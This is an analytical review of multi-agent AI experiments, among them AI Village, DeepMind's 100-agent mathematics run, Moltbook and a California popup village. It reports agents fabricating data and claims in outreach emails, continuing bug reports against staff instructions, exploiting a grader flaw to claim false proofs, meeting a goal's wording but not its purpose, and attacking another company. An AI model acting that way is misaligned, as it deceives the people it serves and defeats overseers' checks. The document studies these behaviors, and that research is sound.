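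The agents also spent much of the campaign on a different subgoal. They reasonably worried that people wouldn't trust a fundraiser run by AI, and according to Asterisk, they then put more effort into building and promoting ways to verify the campaign than into reaching donors. The 2025 team was similarly drawn to Google Docs and progress trackers, and Tekofsky says staff had to urge the agents to do something else.

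Fundraising still qualifies as a group goal in both years. The agents kept fundraising for weeks and worked around obstacles, such as by using the file-sharing service LimeWire when Google Drive failed. There is less evidence that they corrected one another, because most of the corrections came from people.

Working as a group may also add little. AI Digest gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent and found that it was typically about as effective as the whole Village. The Village's agents are long-lived peers with their own goals, and Anthropic similarly observes that agents have trouble working with such peers, though they work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined answer.

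### Spreadsheets, despair and bug reports

o3 had also neglected its assigned goal a month before the games competition. The agents were supposed to test themselves on a benchmark of their own design, but o3 spent days trying to scroll through the version history of a Google Sheet. AI Digest found that o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals in favor of spreadsheets for weeks on end.

Visitors cannot have distracted o3 in these cases, because the chat was closed to them. The pattern also persisted through several changes of assigned goal, which makes it a serious possibility that o3's own goal had changed. But false beliefs could explain much of the pattern. When o3 couldn't find real data, it often made up plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. It also believed at times that it had a phone or a budget. An agent like this could spend a week looking for a spreadsheet that never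 existed while sincerely, so far as the word applies, trying to complete its task. An easy test would have been to give o3 such a spreadsheet and see whether it went back to the games.

Two of OpenAI's models had the habit, so it may have come from the company's training. But GPT-5 joined the Village in August 2025 and worked alongside o3, so it could have picked up the habit there instead.

During the merchandise competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and never listed a product. It concluded that its computer was faulty, spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". AI Digest eventually intervened. Asking for help would have been a sensible subgoal if the computer had been broken, so the agent's goal had not necessarily changed. Its memory reinforced the false belief, because it had recorded earlier errors as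 system faults and so expected the next misclick to be another one.

Gemini's claims also led other agents to doubt their own computers. This may have contributed to their interest in documenting "platform bugs", which is the best candidate for a group goal that nobody assigned. In the last week of August 2025, when the agents were free to do what they liked, they spent most of their time on it. The next week's goal was to form teams and debate. According to the timeline, they held some debates, then abandoned them to document bugs again, although a staff member repeatedly told them to resume debating.

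The agents worked hard on the bug reports and persisted against direct instructions. There is no sign that they objected when a member kept debating, so part of the evidence for a group goal is missing. A shared false belief would also explain the reports, because agents that think their tools are broken have good reason to report it. The agents themselves found that 48 percent of the reported bugs could not be reproduced. If they kept reporting at the same rate afterward, the false belief would be a much weaker explanation.

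Models from late 2025 stayed on task better than earlier ones. AI Digest had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon goals for spreadsheets or invent resources, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress. But new habits appeared in 2026. Tekofsky describes GPT-5.4 repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor it, busywork that no one had asked for.

In Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory, the reason for a behavior changed while the behavior stayed the same. The agent noticed that conversations on agent-only social media were going in circles, and listed the threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, this practical note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". The agent still avoided the same threads, but now to protect its sanity. A reader of the final memory file would infer a goal that was not part of the original decision.

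By June 2026, the agents could organize an event in six days, though with more help than before. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that four agents had a budget of $1,000 and a week of an experienced human organizer's time. They settled on a concept and a venue on the first day. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came. The 2025 team had drawn 23 people to a park after 33 days, and had spent more than eight hours on the imaginary contact list. This comparison has the same problems as the one between the charity drives, but the newer agents clearly spent more of their time on the event itself.

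A second group of agents had the goal of surprising each other. They produced a gallery of 253 web pages, many of which documented the event minute by minute or described the gallery itself. The goal was so vague that it is hard to call this a departure from it. One of these agents, DeepSeek-V3.2, posted monitoring updates about every two minutes until it received an automated message to do something productive. It paused for eight minutes and then resumed posting them.

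Asterisk attributes much of this to open-ended tasks having no clear sign that they are finished. Agents use their own signs instead, which can make them continue too long or stop too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after promising progress, and agents often wound down when another announced that it was finishing for the day.

The magazine compares the Village with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents had to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Each addition may well have seemed useful, so the group could drift far from its goal without any agent deciding to change it.

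### False claims in the service of a goal

Agents can also pursue their assigned goal in ways that nobody wanted. In late 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that most of the emails contained false statements. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made up many of the addresses.

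One of the goals in those weeks was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. The agents built a website for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Asterisk reports that Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that their website was useful, and saved this in memory to include in future emails. By the end, they were writing that Heifer's teams had used the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90 percent.

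Someone who knew only the assigned goal could have predicted that the agents would promote something meant to help the poor. The false claims also make sense if the goal becomes "get organizations to use the website" instead of "reduce poverty", and this substitution seems to be the important step. A charity's refusal is evidence about whether the website is needed, but an agent that only wants more users has a reason to report the refusal as an endorsement.

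It is less clear whether the agents intended to deceive. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Well over a hundred of the emails contained false statements, so the agents must have made most of those statements without expressing any such intention. They may have had intentions they didn't express, or they may have exaggerated and then gradually come to treat the exaggerations as fact each time they condensed their memories.

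Other agents satisfied the wording of a goal but not its purpose. Gemini 3 Pro emptied an inbox by archiving every email at once. In the chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used the chess engine Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves.

### A hundred agents and 71 problems

In a 2026 case study, Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems, some of them unsolved, to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web notes in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* that the researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates and had not set out to test for cheating. Clark summarizes the study in *Import AI 472*.

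Every agent's prompt required genuine proofs and warned that the organizers would detect any attempt to get around the checks. Agents could write on a public board and message each other privately. The software placed every accepted solution in a shared library. Agents also had a private channel for complaints, but nobody monitored it during the run.

In the first 57 minutes, the group correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and its accepted submission appeared in the library, where all the agents could see it. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the flaw to get credit for the remaining 34 problems.

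Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and five more did so after holding back at first. Another 24 refused and objected. The other 62 never found out about the flaw because the episode ended so quickly. The agents that cheated made up 14 percent of the total, but 37 percent of the 38 that knew about the flaw. More agents would have had to choose whether to cheat if the exploit had spread more slowly, and it is not known what they would have done.

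The five late converts were influenced by what other agents did. They saw false solutions enter the library without penalty, and some concluded that the warning in the prompt was a bluff. A problem also left the pool as soon as any agent received credit for it, so agents working on honest proofs kept losing their problems to others that had put in a fraction of the effort. The prompt assigned the goal of doing genuine mathematics, but the environment rewarded being the first to satisfy the grader, and these goals coincided only until an agent found the flaw.

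The objectors did more than refuse to cheat. One filed formal bug reports and stopped work in protest, writing in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. Another used the public board to denounce the cheating and call the whole conference a sham. A third demanded that the organizers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed fixes to the grader.

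None of this stopped the cheating. Agents had no way to dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it, and their complaints went to a channel no one was reading.

The group's goal is more accurately described as genuine proof than as cheating, since most agents kept working towards proofs and a quarter tried to correct those who cheated. Fourteen agents collected credit by cheating, but nothing suggests that they pressed others to join in or cared whether they did. However, the group's final result, with all 71 problems marked as solved, reflected what a small minority had done.

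The written specification included honesty, so the refusals are not strictly emergent. The boycott and the public protest are better candidates because they were responses to other agents and the ban on cheating did not require them. However, one objector suspected that the exercise was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and an agent with that suspicion might protest to pass the test. The evidence also comes from a single run in which all the agents used the same model.

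In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated to attack another company, although nobody had assigned them that goal. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from this and other cases that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups.

### Minecraft agents that declined requests

When Altera let the public onto its Minecraft servers, the agents did not always do what players asked. Robert Yang recalls in BBC Science Focus that an agent "would just say, 'I want to do my own thing,' and run away". The magazine likens this to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that turns all matter into paperclips because someone told it to make them.

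The comparison gives the agents too much credit. In Altera's experiment on roles, the villagers were instructed to keep their current subgoal and given a written preference for working alone. If the public version used similar prompts, an agent that declined a player's request and ran off was following its instructions fairly closely. The request was not an assigned goal in the relevant sense, because the designers had already given the agent something else to do.

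Yang concluded that people wanted assistants that did what they asked, and his company moved on to building them. A more informative test would have been to remove the line about keeping subgoals and count how many requests the agents then accepted.

Training can also work against a goal that designers assign. In a game described by Asterisk, agents in the Village secretly rolled a die each day, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the group's software project by hiding a reference to an egg in it. Some saboteurs announced themselves in the chat, and others were so inclined to be helpful that they could hardly carry out the sabotage. The loyal agents pursued their side of the game, but with more confidence than accuracy. They voted out GPT-5 after DeepSeek claimed to see a coded reference to an egg in GPT-5's badly indented code.

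### What an assigned goal predicts

To judge how well an assigned goal predicts a group's behavior, one has to know what the same agents do without a goal. The Village's free weeks give some idea. In August 2025, the agents used a holiday to plan the Global Data Mosaic, which grew within five minutes from a scavenger hunt into a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a flowchart. They then lost two days trying to share a working form. The agents produce elaborate plans, surplus documents and bug reports in both free and assigned weeks, so the assigned goal does not explain them.

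An assigned goal usually explains what agents work on for as long as the goal lasts. Agents told to raise money set up donation pages, and agents told to hold an event booked a venue. In Smallville, Isabella held the party that the researchers had put in her memory. Predictions of what agents will work on seem safe for a few weeks, although the debate week shows that a group can drop even its assigned subject within days.

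Forecasts of how agents will spend a particular hour are much less reliable. For o3, they would have been wrong for whole weeks. They would have been more accurate for the models of late 2025 and 2026, but those agents still spent long stretches on verification, monitoring and messages to other agents.

Results are even harder to predict because they depend on factors not specified in the goal. The total raised for charity depended on the audience. In *Emergence World*, the GPT-5-mini agents died within a week even though their prompt made living and thriving the ultimate goal. DeepMind's agents followed their prompt for nearly an hour, but less than half an hour later, the group's results were worthless as a record of genuine proofs.

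Whether agents stay on an assigned goal therefore depends on more than the length of the run. The Minecraft team stayed on its goal for 27 hours, longer than the whole DeepMind run, perhaps because it is easy to tell whether the dragon is dead. "As much money as you can" has no such clear end point, and DeepMind's grader could register success where there was none. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same agents two versions of one task, such as raising as much as possible and raising $500 from at least 20 people, and comparing how much of their time they spend on potential donors.

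## How much of the behavior comes from humans

DeepMind's 100 agents all received their prompt from one team, so a reader can check their behavior against a single text. An open network has no such text because each owner configures their own agent. Owners can also tell their agents what to post, and may be able to post in their agents' names. If an account announces a new religion, the idea could have come from the agent, from a personality its owner wrote for it, or from the owner directly.

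### Three degrees of authorship

A dictated post has content that a person supplied, either word for word or by telling the agent what to write about. A persona-driven post follows from a description of the agent that a person wrote earlier, though no one asked for that particular post. An unprompted post has content that neither an instruction nor the persona calls for.

Many posts mix human and agent contributions. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a newcomer to Moltbook, the social network for agents, which wrote that its owner had "philosophied me into existence this afternoon" and then told it to go and post. The owner ordered the post, the afternoon's conversation probably suggested the theme, and the jokes were apparently the agent's own. As with the party in Smallville, it is better to ask separately where each feature came from.

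A post that no human prompted isn't necessarily emergent in the strict sense. Models are trained on a great deal of fiction about machines that become conscious, so an agent that writes about its own consciousness may be reproducing what it learned from that fiction.

### How agents join and post on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum with topical communities. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's personality, memory and schedule in editable text files. It loads the personality file, SOUL.md, into the prompt each time the agent wakes.

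Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a Brazilian analysis of Moltbook, describes how an agent joins the site. A person tells the agent to read Moltbook's instruction file. The agent receives an access key and a link, and the owner claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. OpenClaw then activates the agent at set intervals (four hours or more in the early days), and the model reads the feed and decides whether to post, comment or vote.

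*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Moltbook's documentation, people could watch and configure their agents but not write posts themselves. In practice, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) explains, anyone with an access key could post in an agent's name, and the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected. The database showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

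Agents had default instructions even when their owners wrote none. By July 2026, OpenClaw's default SOUL.md opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", according to Lewis. Moltbook's file suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. If the January defaults were similar, thousands of agents had the same reason to muse about who they were.

Religion and hostility toward humans drew most of the press coverage. On 29 January, an account announced that the Church of Molt was open, with 63 seats for prophets still free, and its followers became known as Crustafarians. A thread called "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge" complained that humans had used agents as slaves. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, already noted that some people appeared to be hijacking the site to role-play as AI.

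### Telling people from agents by the clock

Li tried to separate the two by their timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person gives orders at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts / mean interval

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents on Moltbook were influenced by humans, drawing on 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between posts is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours and about 1 for one that posts at random times. Of the 55,932 agents in the data, 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough to classify. Of these, Li counts the 15.3 percent with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced, and leaves the rest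 undecided.

Li then found the first account to raise each of six famous themes and compared how common each theme was before and after a roughly 44-hour outage in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
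| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that people drove these episodes, and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the first accounts could be classified. Four accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would include no autonomous ones about half the time, because such accounts are rare.

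A fall in a topic's prevalence doesn't show that humans were writing about it either, since interest in a topic can fade on its own. Talk of "my human" fell more steeply than talk of the religion, even though Li traces it to the site's own instruction file.

The deeper problem is that an agent can easily post irregularly without human intervention. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The CoV of its intervals is then √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts one time in five has a CoV of 0.89 and counts as undecided. An outage can even cause an agent that posts regularly to be classified as human-influenced. If an agent posts every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after, including the 44-hour gap in the calculation raises its CoV to about 1.5.

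Li concedes that there are no verified examples of human or autonomous posts to check the method against, and uses the outage to validate it instead. The site reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li takes as a sign that people came back first. But Li explains why 47.9 percent of accounts looked autonomous over the next few days by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before their owners did. These two explanations contradict each other. The data also include 101 comments by four of the busiest accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly down.

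*Form Without Function* (2026) gives direct evidence that an account can have irregular timing and still be automated. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of its data, 99 had irregular timing, yet their median gap between actions was under four minutes. The busiest account produced 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, which Li deliberately excluded, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

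Lewis therefore looks instead for comments posted faster than a person could type. An account called Dominus, which had written about whether it was experiencing anything or just executing instructions, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. But speed shows only that software submitted the text, and the account's owner could still have chosen the subject.

The accounts behind the site's largest spam campaign were thoroughly automated but probably not independent. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's first data collection, nearly all on 5 February and often within seconds of one another on the same post. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator, although their texts were more varied than usual, which fits that explanation poorly. Whether or not one person ran all four, they probably did what someone had set them up to do.

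Other studies of the site have the same problem. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which examines how accounts make claims about their identity, acknowledges that its researchers did not verify that the accounts were non-human.

### Agents that resemble their owners

If owners dictate some posts and write the personas behind others, agents should resemble their owners. Luo and colleagues tested this on 10,659 agents whose owners had linked an account on X. They scored agents and owners on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, and found that agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users.

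The resemblance also held for agents without a public biography, and pairs that matched on one kind of feature tended to match on others. Luo and colleagues infer that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, as they handle the owners' files and conversations. That is plausible, but an agent without a public biography may still have a detailed persona in SOUL.md, a separate file that outsiders can't see. An owner who dictated every post would also produce a strong resemblance.

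The study provides good evidence that people shape what their agents post, but little evidence of how much they author those posts. The direction of influence is less certain than Luo and colleagues claim. They argue that the owners' posts on X came before the agents existed, but they collected each owner's latest posts without excluding any written after the agents were created.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the owner determines what an agent believes and which topics it engages with, so the agent is more a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. This underrates how much the underlying model affects behavior even when the persona is fixed. In *Emergence World*, agents with the same roles and rules committed no crimes on one model and hundreds on another.

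### Whether the agents influence one another

A forum could be full of unprompted posts and still not be a society, if its agents don't affect one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by turning posts into vectors that represent their meaning. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own posts before and after:

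influence = similarity of the agent's next 20 posts to it − similarity of the previous 20

The values centered on zero, though they should usually be positive if agents absorb what they discuss. They looked much the same when the researchers substituted a random post from the same day.

Li and colleagues also checked whether agents learn from votes. They split each agent's posts into blocks of ten and asked whether the next block moved towards the posts that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly. It did so no more than when they shuffled the scores. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, and agents asked to name influential users or posts often invented them. They call the overall pattern "interaction without influence".

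The result is convincing for broad changes of subject, but the method would miss smaller effects, such as an agent learning one fact or picking up one phrase, because these hardly alter the average meaning of 20 posts. The study also compares posts an agent commented on with posts it may have read without commenting. The agents' architecture matters too. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on false claims, agents updated their memories every round, whereas a Moltbook agent may keep nothing from a thread once the session ends.

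Data on who replies to whom support the same conclusion, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In the study of posting times, Ning Li found that only 1.09 percent of commenting links went both ways, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. Lewis cites 4.1 percent from another dataset. Li's figure is probably too low, because the study's full threads cover only 11.6 percent of the site's comments, and a pair looks one-sided if the returned comment falls outside that sample.

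De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, stress the similarities with human forums. In over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents, they found that a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity and that interest in a post faded with time, as on human forums. One difference was that upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. The similarities are compatible with the findings of little influence, because a feed that shows new posts first would make attention fade on almost any site, and a handful of spam accounts can produce very unequal activity without any social interaction.

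### Moltbook after the excitement

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* reports that the founders joined Meta's AI laboratory and that existing users could stay for the time being. A Meta executive valued the site as a registry in which agents are "tethered to human owners", which differs considerably from the idea of a society without people.

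By 1 October, the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 had a verified owner. Exame sampled 24,538 posts and found that 16.7 percent mentioned Crustafarianism in the viral phase, compared with 0.7 percent from June to September. The share with terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4 to 1.1 percent, while the share about agent engineering rose from 15.7 to 27.6 percent. Li had found the religion in only 0.51 percent of posts before the outage, so the two analyses must have sampled or counted very differently.

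Ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the recent posts in the sample, compared with 6 percent in the viral phase. The shift from religion to work may therefore reflect what ten owners want their agents to write about, rather than a change across the community.

### A village where the owners live next door

At Edge Esmeralda, the popup village in California, people could meet the owners of the agents that had contacted theirs. Over four weeks in June 2026, participants sent 4,866 recorded messages to their agents, according to Cosmos Institute, which ran the experiment with the organizers. Many asked practical questions, such as where dinner was.

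The agents also looked for people their owners might like to meet. Participants expressed 505 wishes, for anything from a cofounder to a home for an 85-pound dog. A service called Index Network identified 9,688 possible connections, and agents negotiated over them before any reached a person. The agents could ask questions, demand evidence or refuse. Most negotiations ended within two exchanges. The system presented 572 opportunities to residents, who accepted 147.

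Accepting meant that the two people started chatting. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese account of the village, describes the 147 as face-to-face meetings in its summary, but the organizers' figures don't support that. Some pairs did meet. One organizer overheard a resident tell another, "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you." Hermes is the agent software.

In this system, people supplied the wishes and the agents influenced which ones were acted on. For example, one resident told an agent that a trip to the coast would be nice. The agent mentioned it to other agents, and a person who heard about it through them posted the plan to the village's group chat. About twenty residents also wrote rules for how their agents should negotiate, though nobody had suggested that they do so.

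It is harder to judge how much of the charter came from humans. A resident built a forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on what the organizers call a living constitution. Huxiu describes the drafting as spontaneous, but the organizers don't say who proposed it, what the agents' prompts asked for, or whether any agent followed the result. The posts also came from fewer participants than it appears, since Huxiu reports that two apparent participants in one discussion shared an account.

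A separate project let residents create 82 personas, called Sims, to divide $10,000 of community money. The Sims judged 35 proposals in ten rounds, and software combined their valuations into decisions. The residents' personas drove these judgments. One owner reported that their Sim voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. The owners did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded.

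### Loyal agents and a crowded village

Some agents invented personal details about the people they represented, and some attributed made-up ideas to them. Together, the agents also used up the credits that everyone shared. The organizers conclude that agents aligned with individuals aren't automatically aligned with the group. Each agent may serve its owner well while the village runs out of credits, or while residents receive more promising introductions than they have time for.

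The claim holds logically. It describes the problem of the commons, in which sensible individual choices exhaust a shared resource, and this also happens among people without any AI.

The village offers less evidence for the claim than the organizers suggest. Testing it requires agents that serve their owners well, and agents that make up facts about their owners are individually misaligned. Humans also caused part of the overload. In the organizers' example, four or five people messaged a man after a talk because they wanted to meet him, and the organizers do not say that agents prompted them. The shared credits are the best evidence for the claim, but a spending limit for each agent might have solved the problem without making any agent more public-spirited.

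Huxiu describes a dispute that may be more relevant. An agent called PoolParty proposed packaging and distributing the forum's discussions for profit, and other agents objected that this would turn community conversation into a production line. If PoolParty was serving an owner who wanted income, this is a clear conflict between loyalty to the owner and the common good, but nobody has reported what the owner asked for. The organizers plan to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two, which would at least provide the missing baseline.

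### Which claims human influence weakens

Human involvement most weakens claims about how a behavior began. "Agents founded a religion" is false if a person dictated the founding post, even if many agents joined later. Similarly, a manifesto dictated by a person doesn't show that agents developed hostility of their own. Li's evidence doesn't prove that people wrote these posts, but the open database and the spare keys are enough reason not to rely on the headlines.

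A claim that an idea spread among agents depends on whether the adopters took it up unprompted, not on who started it. A human start can even help, as with the Pastafarian priests in *Project Sid*. But if the adopters' owners read about Crustafarianism in the news and told their agents to join, the idea spread among people rather than agents.

Human influence also weakens the negative findings. An owner who dictates an agent's posts will not change them because of something the agent read, so every such account brings the measured influence closer to zero. Agents left alone might influence one another more than the Moltbook averages suggest.

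Claims about harm depend much less on whether the behavior comes from humans. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6 percent of the agents in their sample had revealed private information about their owners, from occupations to health and money troubles. An owner's privacy is harmed just as much if the agent learned from the owner to share so openly. The source of the behavior matters here mainly for deciding who is responsible.

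For some questions, human influence on the agents is part of what researchers need to measure. Finance.ua's *Meta хочет объединить миллиарды ИИ-агентов Muse в одну сеть* relays a report that over 10 million people have created one of Meta's personal agents, called Muse, and that the company wants to connect them in a network. Predicting how such a network will behave requires studying agents with owners, including careless owners and owners with something to sell.

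Researchers can also measure the degrees of authorship, but not from public posts alone. In the California village, the organizers hosted many of the agents and recorded residents' messages to them. With the residents' consent, a researcher could compare each forum post with the agent's persona and its owner's earlier messages, and mark what the owner had asked for. Even a few hundred posts labelled this way would provide the verified examples that timing methods like Li's lack.

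## Whether reported group behavior survives stricter tests

Claims of emergence are often hard to check because experimenters tend to report one design with one set of prompts. Researchers have proposed two general tests. One is to check a study's design for instructions or clues that could have produced the result. The other is to look for statistical signs of coordination in the agents' behavior.

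### Six principles for social simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles*, a preprint last revised in September 2026, reports an audit of 576 studies that used language-model agents to simulate social behavior, such as cooperation or the spread of opinions. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles.

| Principle | Requirement | What the auditors counted as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | Agents have at least one kind of attribute, such as a personality or a role |
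| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | One agent's output reaches another, directly or through the environment |
| Memory | Agents keep and update an internal state | There are several rounds and some record of earlier ones |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts contain only what the simulation needs | Fewer than three of six language models find steering in the prompts |
| Unawareness | Agents do not know the hypothesis or the design | Fewer than three of six language models identify the experiment |
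| Realism | Claims of likeness to humans rest on data about humans | The study compares its results with such data |

Minimal-Control comes closest to the requirement that the written specification must not already call for the behavior. An instruction violates Minimal-Control if the simulation could run without it but the reported behavior would probably disappear. For example, experimenters may tell agents to talk to their neighbors, but not to be skeptical of what they hear. *Project Sid*'s instruction to keep the same subgoal would probably fail this test. Whether an instruction is acceptable also depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of sharing, but not a study of how selfish people share.

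### What the auditors found

The auditors registered their plan publicly in June 2026 and amended it once before screening papers. They searched four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026. Three language models screened the 2,575 records, and on a sample of 100 titles and abstracts their majority vote matched the human reviewers' decision 97 times. The 576 studies came from the 350 papers that remained.

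Of these studies, 91.1 percent clearly failed at least one of the six principles, and only 14 studies, or 2.4 percent, met all of them. The rest did not report enough information to judge.

A study can easily fail one of six tests, so the rates for each principle are more informative than the share of studies meeting all six. More than 80 percent of studies met each of Profile, Interaction and Memory, but fewer than half met each of the other three. If the principles were independent, about 4 percent of studies would meet all six at these rates. Dropping Realism would raise that to only about 12 percent, so Realism alone doesn't explain the poor result.

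The table gives the rates for the kinds of study closest to the experiments on agent societies. It excludes cases where the auditors lacked the information to reach a verdict.

| Kind of study | Studies | Met Minimal-Control | Met Unawareness | Met Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended agent societies | 10 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Emergence of norms, institutions and culture | 27 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 24.0% |
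| Collaboration and division of labour | 22 | 27.8% | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| Coordination games | 8 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Spread of information and misinformation | 31 | 34.6% | 30.8% | 69.0% |
| All studies | 576 | 46.7% | 37.7% | 36.1% |

The auditors give Smallville and Moltbook as examples of open-ended societies. The first two percentages in that row represent 3 and 7 out of only 8 studies, so one different verdict would change either by 12.5 points. The high score on Unawareness probably follows from how the auditors defined the group. These studies have no single target phenomenon, so a model has little to recognize.

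The 27.8 percent for collaboration and division of labour corresponds to 5 of 18 studies. Designers can reasonably tell agents how to work together if all they want is a working team. Doing so becomes a problem when they present the teamwork as something the agents worked out for themselves.

The verdicts on steering are less reliable than their precise figures imply. GPT-5.6 Terra approved 28 percent of the studies' prompts, while Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 73 percent. The auditors also compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations. The six models averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They often treated an assigned personality as steering, which the human judges did not.

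On average, a model flagged 50.6 percent of prompts as imposing constraints that determined the outcome in advance. The auditors' summary is too strong because it says these prompts did determine the outcome, when in most cases nobody deleted the flagged words to see whether the outcome changed. The auditors also consider their compliance rates upper bounds, because researchers who withhold prompts may be hiding problems. For Minimal-Control, however, the models' tendency to flag personalities pushes the measured rate down.

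### Recognizing an experiment

On average, the six models correctly identified a study's aim in 65.2 percent of cases. Each model was given the study's instructions, then told to forget them and work out what the user intended. It was also asked to say whether this was a replication of a social experiment and to name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you".

This question is leading because it reveals that there is an experiment to find. A high score shows that models can identify the study when asked, but not that an agent recognizes it unprompted during a run. The test also used models from 2026, whereas many of the studies used much older ones. In a pilot with earlier models, the average was 50.8 percent. The auditors infer that the problem grows as models improve, which is plausible, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers.

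Recognizing an experiment also doesn't necessarily change what an agent does. Barrie and Törnberg found that most models recognize a coordination game, but a player that recognizes the game still has to pick a letter. In some cases recognition clearly does matter. When the auditors reran an experiment on friendships and enmities, agents frequently cited the relevant psychological theory in their reasoning before deciding whom to like.

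The auditors suggest repeating such experiments with models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, which its makers describe as a vintage model from 1930. The training data of such a model should not include experiments that psychologists devised later. If the model still behaved like a modern one, recognition of the experiment would be a poor explanation of the behavior. A difference in behavior, however, could also arise because the historical model is less capable.

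### Five experiments run again

The auditors reran five experiments whose original researchers had released their full code and claimed that the results resembled human behavior. Each experiment broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness. At least four of the reruns used older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3).

In an experiment by Liu, Chen and others (2024), 30 agents discussed a false news story that two of them had received at the start, and belief in it spread. The prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. When auditors deleted this instruction, the share of agents that believed the story at the end fell from 56 to 33 percent. These are averages over six stories with three runs each.

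The auditors also reworded the prompts, because *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and similar work had pointed out that results can depend on wording. The gap shrank to 16 points but didn't close. The auditors say the original effect largely collapsed, which seems exaggerated because a third of the agents still believed the story. The published test statistics and p-values for these comparisons don't match, though both indicate a real difference.

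The agents apparently took the instruction's mention of human bias as a cue to be gullible. They repeated the instruction in their reasoning and endorsed the false story, even though an agent that distrusts unfamiliar claims should resist a story it has never believed. Without the instruction, they often called for independent verification, and when the story was a scientific falsehood, in nearly every run all the agents disbelieved it within five rounds.

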